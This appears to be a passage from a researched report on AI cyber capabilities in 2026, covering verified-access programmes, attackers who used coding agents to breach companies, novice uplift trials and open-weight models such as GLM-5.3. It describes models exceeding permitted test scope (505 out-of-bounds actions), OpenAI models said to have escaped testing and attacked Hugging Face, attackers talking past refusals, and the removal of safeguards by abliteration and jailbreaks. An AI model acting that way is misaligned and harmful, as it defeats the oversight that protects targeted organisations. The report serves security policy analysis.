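Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks all applicants to describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use, and show evidence of experience. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for a published vulnerability. A small firm with no such credential must, among other requirements, have existed for at least a year and employ two certified testers, so a new firm may have to wait.

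An outside company, Persona, verifies for OpenAI that a business is genuine, and OpenAI then checks whether the business is suitable (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lifts every restriction. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

### What identity checks add, and what they miss

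Checking identity gives the developer information that is not in the text of a request. In the example above, suppose that verified defenders send 20,000 of the million requests, including 8,000 of the 9,999 harmless ones that the filter blocks. If the developer turns the filter off for them, and all 100 malicious requests come from other people, the filter still catches 99, and the number of harmless requests it blocks falls from 9,999 to 1,999. About 95 per cent of blocks are still mistakes, but defenders have much less reason to complain.

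The result is worse if some attackers have verified accounts. Suppose ten of the 100 malicious requests come from verified accounts, and nothing blocks them. The filter catches about 89 of the other 90, so about 11 malicious requests get through instead of one. The verified group, which the developer trusts most, would then send one malicious request in every 2,000, five times the overall rate. This could happen because a verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Real programmes keep some safeguards on for verified users, which would catch some of the ten.

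A passport check establishes who applied, but not who is using the account a month later or whether that person has permission to test a particular system. A thief who takes over an approved account gets the access that came with it. An account holder can sell access or pass on other people's requests for a fee, and a qualified tester may also be a criminal.

Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. It doesn't stop an account holder from selling access. OpenAI forbids resale, but it has to notice a sale before it can act. Anthropic requires members, except some organisations, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Verification also makes a ban more effective, because a person who has shown a passport cannot simply sign up again with a new email address.

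### How the terms changed during 2026

OpenAI's February pilot verified individuals through an automated identity check and invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the pilot would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. The company said it wanted clear, objective criteria for access because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

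OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that by May, vetted users could get help with analyzing malware and reverse-engineering programs without their source code. OpenAI offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. In August it introduced the Blue and Red tiers, both open to approved individuals.

Since then, the terms have tightened for people without an organisation. By the end of November, OpenAI no longer accepted individual applications for Red, though it said some people might have access as an exception. In August, Blue had loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then described as state of the art for security work. But GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only organisations approved for Red can have them reduced. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6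 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

Anthropic, by contrast, widened access. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the programme as it stood in July, when it had a single level and did not cover the Mythos models. In October the company added the three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. An independent researcher with a paid account and an approved application can now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. Defense Access safeguards still apply, so this is not full Glasswing access.

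In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. When it introduced the tiers in October, its *Cyber Verification Program* page gave a target of seven business days. By December, the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. Anthropic sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applications with the US government.

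Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August, a technical error at OpenAI disrupted some members' access to Blue. OpenAI apologised and asked those it had emailed to apply again under its current rules, without promising to restore their access. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user who had been a member for more than a month writes that the new check found him ineligible and that support staff could not change the result. His case shows how little a member can do when an automated check goes wrong, though the thread cannot show how many people had this problem.

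The companies also have considerable discretion over who gets access. OpenAI wants objective criteria, but it considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but they can exclude an honest defender who has nothing to correct in the application.

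### Hugging Face's own account

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, a few days after detecting the intrusion. Its engineers had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to work out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the data to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

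The engineers then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials recorded in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face complained that safeguards had hindered its own work, while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". It did not yet know that the attackers were the OpenAI models that had escaped from testing, where they ran without safety filters. The attack is therefore not evidence about whether restrictions on public access stop criminals, because the models came from inside the laboratory that applies those restrictions.

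It is unclear whether verified access would have helped. Schneier writes that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and Fortune (2026) mentions a single unnamed American model. Schneier also suggests that Hugging Face's French origins probably kept it out of the special programmes, but offers no evidence. Hugging Face does not mention applying to one.

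OpenAI had been unlocking malware analysis for vetted users since at least May, so Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, goes a little too far when she says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. But neither OpenAI's programme nor Anthropic's suited a company that discovered during an attack that it needed access. Even Anthropic's target of two business days was longer than the whole analysis took with GLM-5.2.

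Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The advice is easier to follow for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a hospital, which may not have suitable machines or anyone who knows how to set up the model.

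### Whether restriction disarms defenders

Schneier and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent supporter of open models, both use the incident to argue that restricting models takes tools away from defenders. Ng concludes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that open models increase safety by making defence easier. He compares a language model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on who uses it than on how it was made. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but would rather emphasise responsible use.

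Hugging Face's experience supports part of Ng's argument. When hosted models were unavailable, an open model did the work and let the company keep sensitive data in-house. The case does not show that open models increase safety overall, because Ng counts the benefit to one defender but not what attackers gain from the same model. His hammer comparison also partly weakens his argument. If the user matters more than the tool, checking users is a sensible policy, and a developer can do that only with a hosted model.

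Schneier also argues that defenders need the best models available, because as models improve, newer ones will attack software that older ones wrote. This concern partly applies to OpenAI's current terms, under which an individual with Blue gets fewer refusals on older models but not on the newest. However, even unverified users can have the newest models review their code and write patches. The individual is at a disadvantage mainly in work that looks like attack, such as analysing malware or testing whether a flaw is exploitable.

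Developers reply that they can admit more people, and do it faster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the head start that defenders get the "defender's window", and every week a defender waits for approval shortens it. OpenAI has extended access to more institutions, including NATO, which has used up to 300 billion tokens a month according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That figure covers one very large organisation, though, and neither company has published how many small applicants it turns away.

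Faster vetting would resolve much of Hugging Face's complaint, particularly if companies applied before they were attacked. OpenAI has listed incident response among the uses of Blue since August, and Anthropic now does the same for Defense Access. A company that gets either one before an attack should get fewer refusals, although both developers warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

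In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes dropping most of the vetting. He wants developers to make strong security skills widely available in hosted models and to rely on monitoring and quick action against abusers. He argues that attackers are unlikely to depend on a service where a dedicated team watches for them, and that defenders outnumber attackers. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with hosted models is a counterexample to the first claim. Monitoring also starts only when someone uses the model, so an attacker may have a working exploit before the developer closes the account.

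Faster approval would not solve the problem of confidential data. Anthropic's programme normally requires data retention, and OpenAI's approval does not by itself exempt users from it. An incident responder may have good reasons, or a contractual duty, to keep a log full of passwords away from any outside company. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but this option was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, many responders with such data will have the same reason as Hugging Face to run an open model themselves.

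Many small organisations also have no security staff who could apply. They buy protection from outside firms, and both developers restrict how those firms can use the models for customers. OpenAI forbids members to use Trusted Access on behalf of customers and refers them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a further approval for each service a firm offers, and does not yet accept products in which customers can give the model their own instructions. These rules make resale harder, but they also add a step before the models can help protect organisations such as hospitals and local utilities.

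## What people without security training have done with these models

OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their more permissive models mainly for people who already work in security. How much this protects people depends on what everyone else can do with the ordinary models. If untrained people can use a public model to break into companies, its safeguards may hold back many would-be criminals who have no other means. But the same safeguards also block useful work if untrained people can use the model to find flaws and get them fixed.

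### The attacker who left his logs behind

The best-documented attacker with little skill is the hacker in Uren's essay, who got into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The evidence comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. A friend of the research group discovered that someone had taken over a server and was attacking other companies from it. The friend copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. The attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex there. Both are coding agents, programs that let a model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The agents kept logs of their sessions, so OALABS obtained the attacker's instructions, the models' written reasoning and any policy violations the models had flagged.

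Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who did almost everything through Claude, often giving it only vague instructions. Claude looked for services that a company had exposed to the internet, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. After each success it drafted a report estimating in dollars what the data might be worth. Analysts could see directly which work the man did and which Claude did, whereas many reports of AI-assisted attacks infer the model's role from the style of the code left behind. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical work that the attacker seemed unable to do himself.

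OALABS describes part of this work under the heading "N-Day Exploit Development". An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, so the exploits did not necessarily rely on new discoveries. A company that has installed the fix for an N-day is safe from attacks that use it.

The models rarely objected. Claude's nine flagged violations and Codex's one came from at most 1 per cent of the sessions. The attacker used Codex much less than Claude, so its lower count does not show that GPT-5.2 was more lenient. Most of the objections came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, often on the grounds that an authorised tester would not do this. By then he already had the data, and he got past most of the objections. OALABS also ran into several policy violations when it used Claude to build a program for analysing the logs.

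Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money. He also carelessly revealed his identity to the analysts by having Claude edit his CV in the same set of sessions.

Withholding Mythos Preview would not have stopped this man, who used public models that were at least a generation old by the time of the report. Checking the identity of account holders might not have stopped him either. He had copied his Claude installation from a software developer's server, and his files contained other stolen installations, so a check would have identified a legitimate customer. Monitoring was more likely to stop him, because every request went through a hosted model. OALABS and Uren both think an attacker could now do the same with an open-weight model, but their view is not based on a test.

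### Other attackers with limited skill

Some unskilled attackers got less help from the models. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an individual or small group that used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly used passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited any vulnerability in the firewalls. From the firewalls, the attacker got into several organisations' internal networks and copied complete databases of login credentials.

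The attacker failed at almost everything more difficult. According to the attacker's notes, targets had installed patches or closed the ports the attacks needed. The models wrote technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not fix a failed exploit or adapt the commands when a system differed from the plan. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

The OALABS attacker may have done better because he left more of the work to an agent. With a chatbot, the user has to run each suggested command and understand any error message, whereas a coding agent does both itself and tries again. The two attackers also chose different targets, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the agent.

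In August, Cisco Talos published an analysis of AI logs that many attackers had left exposed. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The model objected more and more strongly as this became clear, but it had already written the basic tool. After that, the attacker had to argue with it over each repair.

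Another man knew a lot about bulk email but had little skill in software development. He had AI build a system for sending messages to tens of millions of addresses. The digital signatures that help email providers recognise genuine senders never worked during the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit his messages. The AI spent much of its time fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. Skilled attackers, by contrast, used the models to build sophisticated tools and steadily find previously unknown flaws.

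Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study, whatever their skill, used mostly closed commercial models. The sample is biased towards these models because Talos collected logs from programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Still, many criminals were using hosted models, whose developers can at least hinder them. This may not delay them for long, since Talos also saw one attacker abandon a model with safeguards and finish the job with an uncensored one.

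In September, Anthropic (2026) described individuals who had each used AI agents to keep up attacks on several victims, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled operators. But one of them was a state spy, so the cases are stronger evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can replace training.

### Finds by people who meant no harm

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that company engineers with no formal security training asked the withheld model, Mythos Preview, to find remote code execution vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Such vulnerabilities let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. If members of the public could do this, they would no longer depend on known flaws and unpatched targets.

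The anecdote is the most direct support for Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, but it is weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues do not name the targets or say how many such attempts failed. The engineers also worked at the company that built the model and had security researchers as colleagues. A person with no technical background might not know which program to search or whether the result was genuine.

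The clearest benign case with public models was an accident. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software engineer who wanted to steer his new vacuum cleaner with a game controller. According to Android Authority, he used Claude Code to work out how the device communicated with its maker's servers. In the process, he extracted a digital token meant to prove that he owned the vacuum. The servers accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, and he found that he could watch their cameras and switch on their microphones. He reported the problem to the technology site The Verge.

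The mistake resembles the one in Semgrep's test, where a website shows a record without checking whose it is. Amateurs may find such flaws easier to recognize, because anyone who sees a stranger's living room knows that something is wrong. A memory error deep in an operating system is much harder for an untrained person to judge. The engineer already knew how to write software, though, so his case is weak evidence about people who can't.

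More ordinary finds probably leave no public record. The developer whose complaint about safeguards appeared on techtipsy had got a one-line security fix for his own product before Claude Code stopped. If it had not stopped, he would have had little reason to write about it. Researchers are more likely to obtain and publish a criminal's logs, so published cases may make untrained people's use of the models look more harmful than it is. However, amateurs who report flaws in other people's software can also do harm if they send maintainers findings they cannot check.

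### Experiments with novices

Measuring how much a model helps people requires comparing those who have it with those who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a non-profit research institute, is the largest one on attacking computers. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial.

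Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants with different levels of skill attempted simulated attacks. A randomly chosen half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial had three attack chains, each a series of tasks ending in a completed attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were not statistically significant.

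The models may still have made a difference, because a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. With about 78 people in each group, if roughly half of them completed a chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points either way, and wider for the novices alone.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a 2026 study of a novice learner, also found that AI helped by giving structure and orientation. In the RAND trial, half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those participants had to follow up at least three times. So the safeguards slowed novices down, though they hardly hindered the OALABS attacker.

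A smaller experiment found a clearer gain on easier tasks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift* (a script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs), Che, Poveda and colleagues recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Participants given code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second, task-by-task analysis also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

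Weaker performers also gained more. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of the gap to the best performers. Part of this gain may be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. The researchers chose tasks within a novice's reach, so the study cannot show whether model-written code helps with harder attacks.

These experiments tested models from 2025, and coding agents soon made the RAND results outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no meaningful knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants in the earlier trial had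 almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

This is strong evidence that the technical barrier fell, but the second study included no novices. The researchers already had Claude Code running and knew that each challenge had a solution. In one case, a model used another model's progress on the same system, which saved time and money. None of the systems had defenders who could notice the attack and respond.

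IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams in a three-day hacking contest gained a great deal from AI agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. Hack The Box, the company that published the figures, did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

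These findings may be consistent with the gains for weaker performers in the two trials. A novice facing an easy task mostly lacks a starting point or working code, and a model can supply either. Harder tasks require someone to notice when the model is on the wrong track. The RAND team's later results suggest that newer agents need less of this help, at least on challenges with a known solution.

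### Where a novice still gets stuck

| Part of the work | What a model supplies | What still limits a novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting started | Orientation and working code | Installing and running an agent |
| Using a known flaw | An exploit, and an agent that runs and repairs it | Targets that have installed the fix |
| Moving deeper into a network | Commands and possible next steps | Choosing the right step; active defenders |
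| Finding a new flaw in well-tested software | A search through the code | The cost of many attempts; checking the results |
| Profiting from a break-in | Ideas and price estimates | Carrying them out without getting caught |

The best evidence on moving deeper into a network comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from China. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose that model partly because its safeguards seldom interrupted authorised work. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The study allows a comparison between people with a model, people without one, and the model alone, though the participants were not novices.

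| | People without a model | People with a model | The model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions outside the permitted area | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The model alone scored higher than the average person who used it, so a beginner who only started the agent might have got many findings, though one run isn't enough to show how reliably this would happen. But on its own the model never got past the outer part of the network, while 13 of the 20 people who worked with it did. They intervened most often when trying to go further from a system they had already entered, usually to tell the model what to do next. Someone working without a model got the highest individual score, 158.

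The study also points to a risk for well-meaning amateurs. Fifteen of the 20 people with a model took at least one action outside the area they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without one. Four people accounted for most of the 505 such actions, but the difference remained when Yu and colleagues left them out. In a real test, such actions could interfere with another organisation's systems or break the law, and a beginner may not notice what the agent has done.

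Money matters most when searching for new flaws. Several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000, according to Carlini and colleagues, and Anthropic then paid professionals to check the most serious findings before reporting them. An amateur can search a small or neglected program for much less. All the RAND challenges together cost $20, which suggests that attacking a known flaw is cheaper still. So the best targets for most beginners are probably systems whose owners have not installed existing fixes or still use weak passwords.

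Withholding the most capable model may keep beginners from creating exploits for new flaws, if Anthropic's account of its engineers is typical. It does little to prevent attacks like the ones by unskilled people described here, which needed only public models and poorly protected targets.

### Why cases cannot show how common this is

The breaches at fourteen companies prove that an unskilled person can do serious damage with commercial models, but they don't show how likely the next person is to succeed. Suppose the press reports that ten beginners broke into companies with AI. The reports would be the same whether 20 people had tried, which would mean the models make such crime easy, or 20,000 had, which would mean nearly all of them failed.

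OALABS, AWS and Cisco Talos all worked from files that attackers had failed to protect. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in such evidence, so careless ones are probably overrepresented. Beginners who soon gave up are missing too, because nobody publishes reports on abandoned attempts. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of 289 reported attacks, warns that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of those attacks, it lists only one independent publisher.

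A case report also cannot show what the attacker would have done without AI. Unskilled people could already attack known flaws using programs written by someone more skilled, and the attacker in the AWS case might have guessed many of the same passwords with existing tools. The OALABS case is stronger evidence that AI made a difference because the logs show Claude writing exploits for a man who apparently could not write them himself, but he might have bought some of them or found them online.

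A new trial could give novices a current coding agent and a network with active defenders, which none of these experiments did. Measuring how common such attacks are would also require data from AI developers, who can see how many accounts attempt this work and how often they appear to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much their models could help attackers, and that developers and security analysts build a shared database linking misuse of AI to actual attacks.

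## GLM-5.3 and Kimi: comparable models anyone can download

Between June and November 2026, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, published the weights of four models with strong security skills. On some tests, the last two came close to models that Anthropic had kept from the public. The developer of a hosted model can count the accounts that try to use it for attacks, but nobody can count such attempts when people run a model on their own machines.

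### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can upload them to another site, and the developer has no list of who has a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Developers add much of the protection on a hosted model after release. Anthropic, for example, could apply its new classifier to every Fable 5 user on the day the model returned. Z.ai can publish a safer version of an open model, but an attacker can keep using the old one, and Z.ai can't stop them by closing an account.

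A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mentions abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse, as well as fine-tuning. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can share the modified model. Unrestricted copies were already circulating by the end of September, according to the French site Le Fil IA (2026), in an AI-written summary of a Decoder article.

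Downloaded copies of a model can't be recalled, but the danger from any one model can shrink as people gradually repair the flaws it can find. The model's skill stays roughly what it was at release unless someone trains it further or gives it a better harness. A hospital running unsupported software benefits little from this, because the maker no longer fixes that software's flaws.

### Four releases in five months

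| Model | Announced | Weights published | Closest hosted model in government or developer tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | 16 June | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long attacks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July | Planned for 27 July | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the leaders |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | About 28 August | Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits |
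| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October | November | Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks |

GLM-5.2 came out while the US order against Fable 5 was in force, and it got a lot of press attention. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) rated it about equal to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at about half the running cost. In CAISI's security tests, it did worse than both. It solved 39 per cent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 48 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. The gap with Opus 4.8 was wider on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model is given a flawed version of the engine and the fix, and earns marks for each stage of an attack it reaches, from a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the marks, Opus 4.8 earned 38 per cent and Mythos Preview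 earned 57 per cent.

GLM-5.2's safeguards stopped little besides crude requests. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added published jailbreaks. But it never refused when they set it to work as an agent on ten of the ExploitBench tasks. The hacker in the OALABS logs found the same weakness in hosted models, though their developer could still have noticed and closed his account.

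Kimi K3 was a moderate step forward. In joint tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading American models did so for 20 on average. On the UK institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network if someone first gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not hinder it in any of these tests.

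### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that at first limited the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

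Z.ai had reason to be careful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview acquired its skill through general improvements. If both accounts are right, developers can reach this level in more than one way, and a developer that trails in general ability can catch up faster in security by training for it.

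Z.ai presented the release as a way to help defenders. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects whose maintainers asked. Nobody has published a check of these flaws comparable to the scrutiny Anthropic's ledger received, and the count doesn't show how many the maintainers have fixed.

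The delay resembled Project Glasswing in form, but it had a fixed end. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone running a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The two weeks of work on safeguards therefore made Z.ai's own service safer but did much less to make downloaded copies safer. The more lasting benefit came from any bugs the partners found and fixed in that time.

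### How far behind the open models are

The UK institute measures how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by finding the earlier hosted model that did about as well on the same tests and counting the months between their releases. Its main test has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, taking a program apart without its source code or breaking a weak cipher. A technically minded beginner might solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need more than ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

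On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. In July, the institute therefore estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for models published between January and September 2025.

CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory, which gives every model a score for ability and every task a score for difficulty, both on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

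P = 1/(1 + 10^((d − a)/400)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds, so it succeeds in 10 of 11 attempts. This method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests. GLM-5.2 scored the same as Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. K3's score is much less certain because the two institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

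Epoch AI found a longer lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch AI's security index as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
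| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined security benchmarks | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's security index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show that open models fell back between June and August, because they come from different tests of different models. Matching an open model to an earlier hosted one also gives only a rough estimate of how far behind it is, since the estimate must fall on a release date and hosted models come out every month or two. Public benchmark scores can also be misleading because developers can train for the tests, on purpose or not. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on its own private software engineering test, although Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

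The lag also measures how long ago hosted models were at the level open models have now reached. Open models may take more or less time than that to match today's best. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had jumped ahead in April, and the institute cautioned in its July analysis that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump. K3, which Moonshot announced in July, had not made it, at least for exploits.

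The lag is probably longer on long attacks because small weaknesses add up. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95 per cent of the time will complete the chain in about 19 per cent of attempts. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete it in only about 3 per cent, though the two would look much alike on a single step. This calculation is simplified, since a real attacker can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. The hard steps seem to matter too, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The institute cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

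All these comparisons also involve hosted models in a form that most people cannot use, because CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure their full ability. An attacker who meets those safeguards may get less from GPT-5.5 than from a weaker model that never refuses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the safety of the whole field depends heavily on whichever capable, accessible model has the weakest safeguards, since an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. For attackers who meet safeguards on hosted models, the lag between open and hosted models can be close to zero or even negative.

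### GLM-5.3 beside Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A second test had 100 tasks that required taking complete control of programs from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of them and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

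The differences between the two leaders are small enough to be due to chance. Both models also failed in more than 85 per cent of attempts, even though ExploitBench points them to a known flaw. But an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and GLM-5.2 had not succeeded once on the second test.

In a less formal trial that was closer to real use, one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of this kind of skill.

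Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Amazon's researchers had got past Claude's safeguards in June with a different technique. Anyone who has removed GLM-5.3's refusals from a private copy doesn't need such techniques.

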